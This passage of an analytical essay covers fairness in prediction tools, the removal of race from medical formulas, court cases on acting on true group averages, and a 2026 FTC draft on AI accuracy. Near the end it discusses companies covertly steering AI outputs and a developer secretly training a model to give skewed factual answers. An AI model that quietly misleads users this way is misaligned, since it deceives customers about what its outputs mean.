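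So Jeffrey's division of labour is an ideal that people can only approximate. It works well where records are plentiful and clear, and less well where developers have to interpret them. Developers can reduce this problem by deciding how to interpret unclear records before they know which group will benefit, and by telling the court how much the scores would change if they had chosen differently.

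### The moral choice of what to predict

Choosing which outcome to predict involves a larger value judgment, as with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness. Beigang treats this choice as part of allocative fairness. Suppose an employer knows that new staff are more profitable if they have a parent at the company who can introduce them to colleagues. Applicants who are not Christian are less likely to have such a parent, perhaps because many come from families of recent immigrants. The employer may predict profit accurately for everybody. But if equally talented and diligent people ought to have an equal chance of a job, the employer should not rely on predicted profit alone.

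A norm about decisions can therefore determine what a model ought to predict, but not what the correct prediction is.

The choice can also change how large the difference between groups appears. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants in Broward County were later arrested for a violent crime. This gap is smaller in percentage points than the gap in new arrests of any kind (9 instead of 12) but larger as a ratio (1.75 instead of 1.3). They note that researchers often prefer to predict violent crime, believing that the police record it more evenly. A court might also prefer it because jailing someone to prevent a minor drug offence is much harder to justify morally.

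### What people do with a score

Even a true estimate and a defensible cut-off may not determine what happens to people. Narayanan describes how white defendants benefited more than black ones when Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed less, and not because the scores were more racially biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, releases increased by similar amounts for both races. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the score's calibration or error rates.

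Statistical fairness can also distract people from whether a tool works. Companies that make hiring software advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but Narayanan knows of no company that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video, one tool gave the applicant a much higher score. A tool that chose applicants at random would be useless, but it could pass many audits because its selection rates and error rates would be the same for every group.

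Narayanan also doubts that officials can state their values before they choose a policy. In a 1959 paper, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that administrators find out what they value by choosing between particular policies. If he is right, a judge may not know how many times worse a needless detention is than a mistaken release, but can still choose a rule from a table of decision rules. Officials can discover their values this way without changing any estimates.

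If officials don't make these choices, programmers may make them instead, perhaps by picking whatever is easiest to build. Narayanan thinks this is especially troubling in government, where programmers have no authority to set public values. Algorithms for allocating donated organs, for example, have given more weight to maximising total benefit than to other moral considerations, with little public debate.

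Narayanan's claim that an algorithm's statistical properties have little to do with real outcomes is most convincing when people are free to ignore the score. The link is closer when an institution acts on the score automatically, as the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study did with its highest-scoring patients. How closely a tool's statistics match real outcomes therefore depends on how much discretion its users have.

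### Questions for a decision-maker

A decision-maker can answer the following questions in order. An unwelcome answer to a later question may be a reason to change the decision rule or to stop using predictions, but not to change an estimate that the evidence supports.

1. Is prediction the best use of the money? Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that a welfare programme can sometimes do more good by helping more people than by getting better at identifying the neediest.
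2. Which outcome matters for this decision, and do the records measure it?
3. How accurate are the estimates for each group that anyone could identify, and how much do they depend on doubtful choices about the data?
4. How bad is each kind of error, and for whom? If nobody can say in the abstract, compare the results of several decision rules.
5. Which differences between groups would remain if the predictions were perfect, and what norm makes any of them unfair?
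6. Which lawful decision rule satisfies that norm at the lowest cost, and who would pay?
7. Once the tool is in use, do judges, doctors or officials follow the rule, and what happens to the people they decide about?

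## Leaving race out of medical estimates

Since 2021, many American hospitals and laboratories have removed race from the formulas they use to estimate how well a patient's organs work or how likely the patient is to fall ill. Much of the pressure for this was moral, but the reformers changed the estimates instead of keeping them and moving the cut-offs for treatment. How much accuracy was lost, and which patients were harmed by the loss, varied by formula.

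### Kidney function and the race coefficient

Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. The gold standard, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, is to infuse a chemical into the blood and measure how quickly it passes into the urine. This is impractical for everyday use, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter slowly.

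Creatinine also varies for reasons unrelated to the kidneys. At the same measured GFR, Black participants in earlier studies had more of it on average than other participants, so an equation that ignored race would have made their kidneys look worse than they were. The research group CKD-EPI therefore included race in the equation it published in 2009. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the equation is

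estimated GFR = 141 × (0.9/creatinine)^1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 (if he is Black)

The last factor, the race coefficient, raised every Black patient's estimate by 15.9%. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4, the 2009 equation gives a GFR of 54 if he isn't Black and 62 if he is. A GFR below 60 is a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the same blood test suggested disease only if he wasn't Black. The equation that replaced it in 2021 gives 58 regardless of race.

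The replacement came from a task force that the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up in 2020. It considered 26 approaches over ten months. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, the task force judged them by six criteria, including accuracy against measured GFR and the consequences for care. It then told all US laboratories to adopt an equation that CKD-EPI had refitted to the old data without race. It also called for wider use of cystatin C, a second blood marker that predicts GFR about equally well for Black and other patients without adjusting for race.

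### How the errors moved

CKD-EPI tested the equations on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A plus sign means the equation overestimated kidney function.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Creatinine, 2009 equation with the coefficient deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 |
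| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race (2012) | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race (2021) | −0.1 | +2.9 |

In these data, the 2009 equation overstated Black patients' kidney function, as critics had suspected. But the refitted creatinine equation understates it by about as much and is less accurate for everybody else. The difference between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.6. When CKD-EPI allowed for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the 2009 equation no longer overstated Black patients' GFR, but it understated other patients' GFR.

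Before the task force reported, some hospitals had deleted the coefficient, which produced the largest error in the table. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the federation of European laboratories similarly still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, because fewer Black people live in Europe. This keeps the estimates accurate for the majority.

If average creatinine differs between Black patients and others with the same GFR, no equation that ignores race can be right on average for both groups. How the error is divided between them depends on whose data is used to fit the equation. Black people made up 31.5% of the participants CKD-EPI used to fit the new creatinine equation, but only about 13% of American adults. With fewer Black participants, the equation would have been less accurate for Black patients and more accurate for others, so the seemingly technical choice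 of participants is partly a moral one.

Using cystatin C makes the decision about whether to include race less important. The race-free equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C came within 30% of the measured filtration rate for about 91% of Black patients and about 91% of other patients. The 2009 creatinine equation was that accurate for 85% of Black patients and just under 90% of the others. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes a similar result from a separate study by Hsu and colleagues. Dropping race from creatinine equations increased bias, even after the researchers accounted for other influences on creatinine, but race did not affect accuracy when they used cystatin C.

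### The reasons for the change

The task force's report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, gave four reasons for choosing the new equation: it does not include race, CKD-EPI developed it on diverse data, its potential harms do not fall disproportionately on any one group, and every laboratory could use it at once. The reasons about data and availability are descriptive. The other two are advantages only to someone who accepts a norm, such as that race should not enter care. Cynthia Delgado, the task force's co-chair, acknowledged the role of values in the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*, saying that the approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor". Whether or not the balance was right, the choice did not commit the moralistic fallacy, because nobody had to deny that creatinine levels differ.

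Critics also objected to the coefficient on factual grounds. Doctors did not classify patients by race in any standard way, and *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* mentions the problem of using a yes-or-no coefficient for people who identify as multiracial. Some of the studies behind the equations were old, and none had a representative sample. These are good reasons to expect errors for particular patients.

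A more common complaint, that race is a social category and not a biological one, may be true, but it doesn't show that the coefficient made estimates worse. A social category can predict a blood test result, just as a postcode can predict a house fire. Comparing the estimates with measured GFR would show whether the coefficient made them worse. To conclude that doctors should not use race because it is social, the critic also needs a premise about what doctors ought to do.

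The complaint about transplants mixes a factual question with a moral one. Delgado said in Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021) that the biggest concern was whether the race coefficient had affected referrals for transplantation. If a hospital refers patients once their estimate falls to 20, a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine as a non-Black patient at 20 would have had an estimate of 23 and would have waited longer. Whether this was a mistake depends on how well the patient's kidneys were working. If the 23 was correct, the Black patient was less ill than the other patient. Someone who still wanted an earlier referral would have to argue for it on other grounds, perhaps that Black Americans suffer far more kidney failure and should get help sooner.

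Changing the estimate is also an imprecise way to speed up referrals. CKD-EPI projects that the refitted equation puts about 640,000 more Black adults below a GFR of 60 but only about 40,000 more below 30, which is closer to the level at which doctors consider a transplant. Doctors also use the estimate to decide who can safely take certain drugs, so a lower estimate may get a patient to a transplant clinic earlier but also deny them a drug they could have taken.

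For non-Black patients, the risk is a missed diagnosis. CKD-EPI's figures imply that about 3.1 million fewer of them would count as having chronic kidney disease. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) gives a projection of 5.51 million. Williams defends the old equation by arguing that it led to the same recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. Both sides can claim to treat similar patients alike, because Williams compares patients whose kidneys work equally well, while the reformers compare patients with the same age, sex and blood test result. When creatinine differs by race at the same GFR, an equation based on creatinine cannot meet both standards.

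The task force could instead have kept the estimate and asked hospitals to refer Black patients at a higher GFR. But a separate cut-off could not have satisfied people who objected to using race in care. The US transplant network did accept a race-specific remedy in 2023, when it told hospitals to backdate the waiting time of Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-free equation.

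### Deciding what counts as normal lungs

Doctors test lung function by having a patient blow into a spirometer, which measures how much air comes out. They compare the result with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The reference equations that most of them used from 2012 to calculate that amount also took race into account. Black people blow out 12% to 15% less air on average than white people of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*. Race-neutral equations, which are in effect a weighted average of the old ones, followed in 2022, and the American Thoracic Society recommended them in April 2023.

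Suppose a Black man blows out 2.6 litres in the first second. That is 74% of the race-specific normal value of 3.5 litres, but 69% of the race-neutral value of 3.75 litres. Switching to the race-neutral value raises his disability rating from 10% to 30% under the rules for American veterans. It also rules him out of work as a firefighter, because the standard for that job excludes anyone below 70%.

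Researchers projected what would happen if everyone in the United States switched to the new equations:

| Projected change | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of low lung volume without airway obstruction | +141% | −69% |
| Adults ineligible for firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. Still, the table shows that the change can both help and harm Black patients, because the same lower reading can qualify a patient for a pension and disqualify them from a job.

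Both sets of equations predicted breathlessness, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. The two sets differed by no more than about one percentage point in how often they ranked a person who later fell ill or died below one who did not. At the usual cut-off for abnormal results, however, the race-neutral equations caught more real cases among Black patients and raised more false alarms. Among white and Hispanic patients, they caught fewer real cases and raised fewer false alarms.

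The lung dispute differs from the kidney one because a spirometer measures the patient's air directly, and the equations supply only the values for comparison. The word "normal" can both describe and evaluate. A doctor who infers that a lung capacity is healthy because it is common in a patient's group needs a separate argument for that inference. If pollution or poverty caused the group's low average, a race-specific standard classifies the resulting damage as normal.

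*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* makes this argument after finding that the new race-neutral equations raised the number of Black people with signs of restricted lungs by nearly 40%. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* provides evidence for the argument, reporting that low lung function has similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race.

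If part of the gap reflects body build, however, the new equations classify some healthy people as ill. The harm can be worse than losing a job. Surgeons were less likely to recommend surgery to remove lung cancer in Black patients when they interpreted the test results with race-neutral equations. Some patients would avoid a dangerous operation as a result, but others would miss the chance of a cure.

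Hospitals have dropped race from lung function estimates anyway. Mass General Brigham's *efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* describes the hospital system's switch and a 2025 article calling for remedies for patients whose disability the old equations may have underrated. The case for compensation depends on whether the old ratings were wrong, which is the point in dispute. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) instead urge lung specialists to re-examine decisions based on thresholds. A firefighting standard, for example, would be easier to defend if it tested whether applicants could do the work.

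### Cancer and heart disease

Leaving race out makes Black patients look sicker in estimates of kidney and lung function, but healthier in predictions of some diseases. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in southern California who had had bowel cancer surgery. They built models to predict whose cancer would return within three years, and flagged anyone with a risk above 5% for closer follow-up. They set the cut-off low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

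| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer returned | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate, model without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, model with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, model without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, model with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

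Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures. With race included, the model missed fewer recurrences in every minority group but more among white patients, and the overall false negative rate barely changed (7.2% without race and 7.3% with it). In a group of this size, that means roughly ten fewer missed recurrences among minority patients and about ten more among white patients. For Black patients, the improvement is about one fewer missed recurrence, which could easily be chance.

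Other measures conflict too. The model without race overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients, and including race largely corrected this. Yet the model without race ranked Black patients by risk slightly better. Its net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against needless tests, was also slightly higher for them. For Hispanic patients, following up everyone would have had a higher net benefit than using either model.

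The general case for including race, made in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), is that knowing more about patients should make predictions more accurate and decisions better. The paper criticizes advocates of race-free medicine for not having studied how it would affect those decisions. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) studied this for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. They took models that use race, assumed that these were accurate, and averaged race out of them.

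The race-free estimates were badly miscalibrated. For instance, they understated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer. But between 95% and 98% of people would have received the same recommendation if race had been included, because only those near the cut-off were affected. Those people also lost little from a different recommendation. Doctors who prescribe statins above a risk of 7.5% are judging that the benefits and burdens are equal at 7.5%. If the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise fall ill is 1, the burden of treating anyone is 0.075. A patient with a true risk of 9% who goes without the drug then loses 0.09 − 0.075, or 0.015. Someone who would fall ill and goes without it loses 1 − 0.075, or 0.925, about as much as 62 such patients.

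Across the population, the race-free heart model provided 388 units of benefit per 10,000 people, and using race added only 2 more. The earlier *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found a similar pattern. Using race was worth about $7.77 per person for Asian patients, $1.60 for white patients and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic patients.

If there were enough statins only for people with a risk above 12%, a patient at the cut-off who missed out would lose 0.045, three times as much as in the example above. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of 533. Accuracy therefore matters most when treatment is scarce, as it is with donated kidneys, which are in very short supply.

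The reasons for taking race out of the kidney equation lead to different conclusions about a formula for rationing statins. Someone who objects to the race coefficient because it disadvantaged Black patients should want race in the statin formula, since leaving it out would mean some Black patients at high risk go untreated. Someone who thinks doctors should never use race can oppose it in both, but has to accept that consequence.

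### What more data could settle

A cheap, routine cystatin C test could end much of the kidney dispute, because it would remove most of the reason for using race. Researchers could compare when patients joined the transplant list before and after 2021 to see whether the new equation got Black patients listed earlier, although they would have to separate its effect from that of the backdated waiting times. For lungs, they could follow people whom only the new equations classify as impaired. If these people fall ill more often than others of the same age with normal results, the old equations were failing to detect disease.

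For cancer and heart disease, much depends on whether the records are equally good for every group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* considers records that are worse for Black patients. If doctors have recorded a smaller share of the cancers in Black families than in other families, "no family history" is less reassuring for a Black patient, and a model that uses race can adjust for this. But Coots and colleagues warn that if doctors have failed to diagnose the disease being predicted, a model that uses race can reproduce their mistakes. Checking the records against independent tests would show which problem is worse.

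Data can also show how much benefit a formula loses when it leaves out race, but not whether that loss is acceptable. A doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) welcomes new guidelines that estimate the risk of heart disease without race, and describes dreading the computer prompt "Black, White, or other?" at the end of a careful visit. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race adds about half a percent to the benefit of the heart model. A patient who resents being asked and one who wants the most accurate estimate could agree on that figure and still want different formulas.

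## Laws that forbid acting on true group averages

The hospitals that dropped race from their formulas changed the estimates. Courts have more often left a statistic unchanged and forbidden people to act on it. In three well-known sex discrimination cases, judges struck down rules based on a difference between men and women without having to deny the difference. In a current American dispute, the federal government argues that laws against discrimination push companies to falsify what their AI systems tell people.

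### Beer and young men

In the 1970s, Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended this as a road safety measure. Its most relevant evidence was that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drink-driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The US Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Craig v. Boren* (1976).

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that the disparity was "not trivial in a statistical sense". But he held that a law may treat the sexes differently only if doing so serves an important aim and is substantially related to it. He found a 2% arrest rate among young men too weak a link to justify restricting all of them. The state had also banned only the sale, so a young man could still drink beer that a woman his age had bought.

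Brennan had doubts about the figures too. He suggested that police might arrest reckless young men while reckless young women were "chivalrously escorted home". His main argument did not depend on this factual objection. He noted that studies also showed unusually low rates of problem drinking among Jews and Italian Catholics, and that if statistics alone decided the matter, a state could write its alcohol laws to favour them. He thought this kind of proof was "in tension with the normative philosophy that underlies the Equal Protection Clause", the constitutional guarantee that states will treat people equally.

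Justice William Rehnquist dissented. He thought the court should ask whether young men drive drunk so much more often than young women that different treatment is justified, even if few young men do. In another set of arrest figures in the case, the ratio was 427 men to 24 women. He also saw no reason to give men special protection, since they had not suffered systematic discrimination.

Justices Rehnquist and Brennan compared the arrests with different totals. If the state treats being male as a sign of drink-driving, it identifies more than nine in ten of the young people arrested, but 98% of the young men it identifies had no such arrest. Rehnquist's ratio shows that sex is informative. Brennan's percentage means that the rule burdened 49 men without an arrest for every man with one. Neither figure establishes how many people a state may burden to stop one drunk driver. Like Brennan's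 test, Rehnquist's requires a norm, in his case to decide whether the difference is large enough to justify the rule.

### Pensions and longer lives

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid the same monthly pension to men and women with the same salary, age and length of service. Because women live longer on average, it made women contribute 14.84% more than men. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex.

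Nobody disputed that women as a class live longer than men. Justice John Paul Stevens called this "unquestionably true", but pointed out that many women die younger than the average man. "Even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason", he wrote, for disqualifying someone it doesn't fit. If a job requires height, for example, an employer may not reject a tall woman just because most women are too short.

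Chief Justice Warren Burger replied in dissent that nobody can know in advance how long a particular woman will live. An employer can measure an applicant's height, but a pension fund has to rely on averages of some kind. Burger thought that separate tables for the sexes treated women "as individually as it is possible to do". His argument answers the height example well, so the remaining dispute is over which averages an employer may use and what it means to treat men and women equally.

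Suppose a pension pays $1,000 a month, and retired men draw it for 15 years on average and women for 17.2 years. Ignoring interest, the average man receives $180,000 and the average woman about $206,000. If women contribute about 15% more, both sexes can expect the same return on each dollar, but women take home less pay. If everyone contributes the same amount, take-home pay is equal, but women can expect a better return. As long as women live longer and monthly pensions are equal, no scheme can equalise both take-home pay and expected return.

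Burger's side could object that equal contributions force men to subsidise women. Stevens answered that in any insurance scheme, the better risks subsidise the worse ones. Unmarried workers were already subsidising the pensions of married workers, and he thought that "nothing more than habit makes one 'subsidy' seem less fair than the other". This shows that a subsidy is not unfair in itself, but Stevens had to rely on Title VII to show that an employer must provide one. He added that actuaries could also find racial differences in life expectancy, and that the statute plainly did not let employers cut take-home pay because of them.

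The court refused to order refunds of past contributions, because large unexpected debts could have endangered pension funds and the people who depended on them. It also said employers could set aside equal sums for everyone and let retirees buy the largest pension they could get on the open market. A woman who did so might still have received less each month than a man with the same savings.

### Insurance in the European Union

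A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from using sex to calculate premiums and benefits, but it let member states allow exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged this provision, and in March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down, effective 21 December 2012.

The judges relied on the right to equal treatment of men and women in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and on the directive's aim of ending premiums based on sex. They held that an exemption with no end date was incompatible with that aim. They did not question the actuarial data. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had argued that men and women might not be in comparable situations, because their insured risks might differ.

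"Comparable" can mean that people have similar risks or that they are entitled to the same treatment. The Council used it in the first sense. The judges took it from the directive that men and women were comparable, so their ruling enforces a norm that legislators had already adopted but gives little reason to accept it. The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had defended the norm by arguing that sex, like race, is a characteristic people cannot choose, and that insurers should not use it as a convenient substitute for the causes of risk. The students in Tetlock's insurance experiments who rejected accurate but race-linked premiums may have had a similar norm in mind.

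Insurers warned that young women would pay more for car insurance and that men would get smaller annuities (lifetime incomes bought with a lump sum). Since the change, insurers have had to offer the same price to a man and a woman whose other details match. But average prices have not become equal. According to the British comparison site Confused.com, men's average car insurance quotes were about £27 a year higher than women's when the ruling took effect and about £101 higher four years later.

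This does not prove that insurers evaded the ruling, since men may drive more expensive cars, drive further or make more claims, and premiums rose overall during the period. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, found more direct evidence when he compared British quotes for people in different occupations before and after the ruling. He found signs that quotes for young drivers in mostly male jobs had risen relative to quotes for those in mostly female jobs.

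An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 young men each cost an insurer £1,200 a year on average and 100 young women each cost £800, whatever they drive. If 80 of the men and 20 of the women have powerful cars, the insurer can ignore sex and price by car:

| | Men | Women | Premium that covers costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful car | 80 | 20 | £1,120 |
| Small car | 20 | 80 | £880 |
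| Average premium paid | £1,072 | £928 | |

The gap between the sexes falls from £400 to £144, and the 20 women with powerful cars pay more than they would at a flat price of £1,000. The European Commission's 2011 guidelines allow insurers to use factors correlated with sex, such as engine size, if these are risk factors in their own right. In the example, the car has no effect of its own on risk, so the guidelines would not allow this pricing. In practice, engine size probably affects risk and is also correlated with the driver's sex, and a regulator would need the insurer's data to separate the two.

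Annuity providers can also respond by changing what they sell. Before the ruling, the economists Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild simulated a ban on sex-based annuity prices in Britain. They found that insurers could halve the amount the ban transferred from men to women, compared with a single compulsory contract, by offering a menu of contracts from which men and women would choose differently. It is therefore much easier to enforce equal prices for identical applicants than equal average prices for men and women.

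### Federal orders on truthful outputs

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". It covers only the government's own purchases. Trump objected to ideas including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, and his complaints included a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images.

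Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, affects private companies too. In it, he told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain how federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". His example was a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". The law covered unequal effects on protected groups as well as unequal treatment, and he said it might force AI models to produce false results.

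Colorado has since replaced that law. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit. A federal court then told Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the law, or any amended version, until the state had finished writing its rules and the court had ruled on the case. In May, legislators passed Senate Bill 26-189, which requires disclosures about automated decisions and gives consumers new rights from 1 January 2027. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. The new version measures AI systems against existing federal and state civil rights laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026).

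On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC released its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Both FTC commissioners voted for it. They think Colorado's revised law raises many of the same concerns as the original.

### The Commission's argument, premise by premise

The Commission's case against AI companies, and then against Colorado, can be set out in eight steps:

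1. AI companies tell customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best output they can for the customer's purpose.
2. Reasonable customers therefore expect this.
3. Some companies may steer outputs towards another aim, such as equity, without telling customers.
4. This can affect customers' choices.
5. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices.
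6. Undisclosed steering can therefore break federal law.
7. Colorado's law puts pressure on companies to steer outputs in this way, because it may make them liable for discriminatory results.
8. Federal law overrides a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers, so it may override Colorado's.

Up to step 6, the argument does not commit the is-ought fallacy, because it includes the norm that businesses ought not to mislead their customers, which Congress wrote into law long ago. The Commission does not require every output to be true. It excludes "hallucinations", mistakes caused by a model's technical limits, although a company may not misstate how common they are. Customers may also ask for inaccurate outputs. *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the Commission's example of a user who cares more about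 entertainment than accuracy. A company can also pursue aims its customers did not ask for, if it tells them prominently enough.

The norm is also attractive because a court that relies on secretly lowered risk scores will make bad decisions without knowing why. The Commission gives a similar example, in which a developer secretly trains a model to answer factual questions in a way that corrects what the developer believes are "historical injustices". A student who asks such a model who signed a treaty has good reason to object to that.

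The first problem is at step 7, because Colorado's law governs decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, another law firm's summary, reports the Commission's premise that people use AI systems to get "accurate predictions, recommendations, or decisions". But a decision, unlike a prediction, cannot be accurate, as Beigang argued.

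Suppose a company sells landlords a tool that gives an applicant a 12% risk of missing rent and recommends refusing anyone above 10%. The tool refuses a larger share of one racial group than of another. The company could reduce the gap in several ways:

- It could report a risk of 9% while believing that the risk is 12%.
- It could raise the recommended cut-off to 15% for everyone.
- It could replace a poor input, such as a faulty criminal record, with a better one, such as the applicant's history of paying rent.

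Only the reported 9% is false. Raising the cut-off changes the advice but not the estimate, and a better input may make the estimate more accurate. So a law that holds companies responsible for unequal results does not necessarily make them falsify anything, though it may give them a reason to if lowering the numbers is cheaper.

The Commission has a better case where a tool outputs only "accept" or "decline", without a probability. If the company advertises "decline" as a prediction that the applicant will cost the landlord money, but sets the cut-off to balance results across races without saying so, it misleads the landlord about what "decline" means. It could fix this by publishing the cut-off and the reason for it.

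Acting on an accurate output may also be unlawful. The Los Angeles utility's life expectancy tables were accurate, but Title VII still did not allow it to charge women higher pension contributions. Whether ignoring the difference in life expectancy makes software's output less accurate depends on what the output is supposed to be. Calculating the same contribution for men and women gives the employer the correct amount under the law, but ignoring the difference would worsen an estimate of how long retirees will live.

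### Whether customers have been promised accuracy

Steps 1 and 2 are descriptive, so the Commission needs evidence for them. It quotes advertising that calls Anthropic's model Claude "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's model Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". Sayyed (2026), in a comment for the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the Commission must find an implied promise rather than assume one. The Commission's own policy on deception requires outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand an advertisement if its meaning isn't evident. A few companies' slogans do not show what an employer expects of a hiring tool.

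In its comment, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) also argues that consumers may reasonably expect an AI tool to obey the law, including laws against discrimination. The Commission concedes that nobody expects a system to produce content that is clearly outside the protection of the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. The First Amendment does not protect discrimination in hiring, so the ACLU says that, by the Commission's own reasoning, consumers would not expect an AI tool to discriminate in hiring either.

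One piece of the ACLU's evidence is weak. The ACLU cites a survey in which 91% of British adults said that AI systems *should* be developed and used in ways that treat people fairly, but people can want fair treatment from a system without expecting it. Both the Commission and its critics would need to ask customers what they think a product actually does.

The answer may also depend on who is asked. The FTC has long counted both the buyers of a product and the people a company uses it on as consumers. A landlord may expect a screening tool to minimise unpaid rent, while an applicant may expect it to ignore race and faulty records. Telling the landlord what the tool is designed to do would not necessarily inform the applicant.

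### Whether correcting bias makes outputs false

The ACLU also accuses the Commission of drawing a "false dichotomy" between obeying discrimination law and giving accurate results. It cites a LinkedIn recommendation algorithm that promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting that would make the recommendations a more accurate guide to who can do the job. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness had a similar fault.

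In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the Commission of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. The Commission's draft is narrower and targets steering that companies hide. But it would also be wrong to claim that addressing bias never reduces accuracy. If the records are sound and two groups repay loans at different rates, giving both groups the same average estimate makes the estimates less accurate. Each correction has to be tested to see whether it helps or harms accuracy.

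In a 2026 joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (an online civil liberties group) go further and deny that a language model has any unaltered state the Commission could return it to. A model that has only learned to predict text has little practical use. Developers make it useful by training it on human judgments about which answers are better, and those judgments reflect values. The three groups think the idea of accuracy is clear for software that reads medical scans, vaguer for software that judges job applicants, and incoherent for a language model as a whole.

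This is a strong objection to a general duty to make models accurate or neutral. It is weaker against the Commission's example about facts, because the groups admit that individual factual claims in an answer can be true or false. A developer who deliberately trains a model to give a false date cannot excuse it by pointing out that all training involves choices.

### Free speech and the power of the states

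The joint comment mainly objects that a government agency would judge which outputs are accurate enough. It compares the policy to federal officials telling any newspaper that put ideology before accuracy to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. It also warns that a future Commission could use the power against model outputs about vaccines or the climate. The draft also singles out one side of a political argument, since its example aims are "equity" and the correction of historical injustices.

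The Commission would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that it is regulating misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That defence works best when a company has broken a specific promise. It works less well when the Commission has inferred the promise from the nature of the product, because almost any editorial choice could then count as breaking it.

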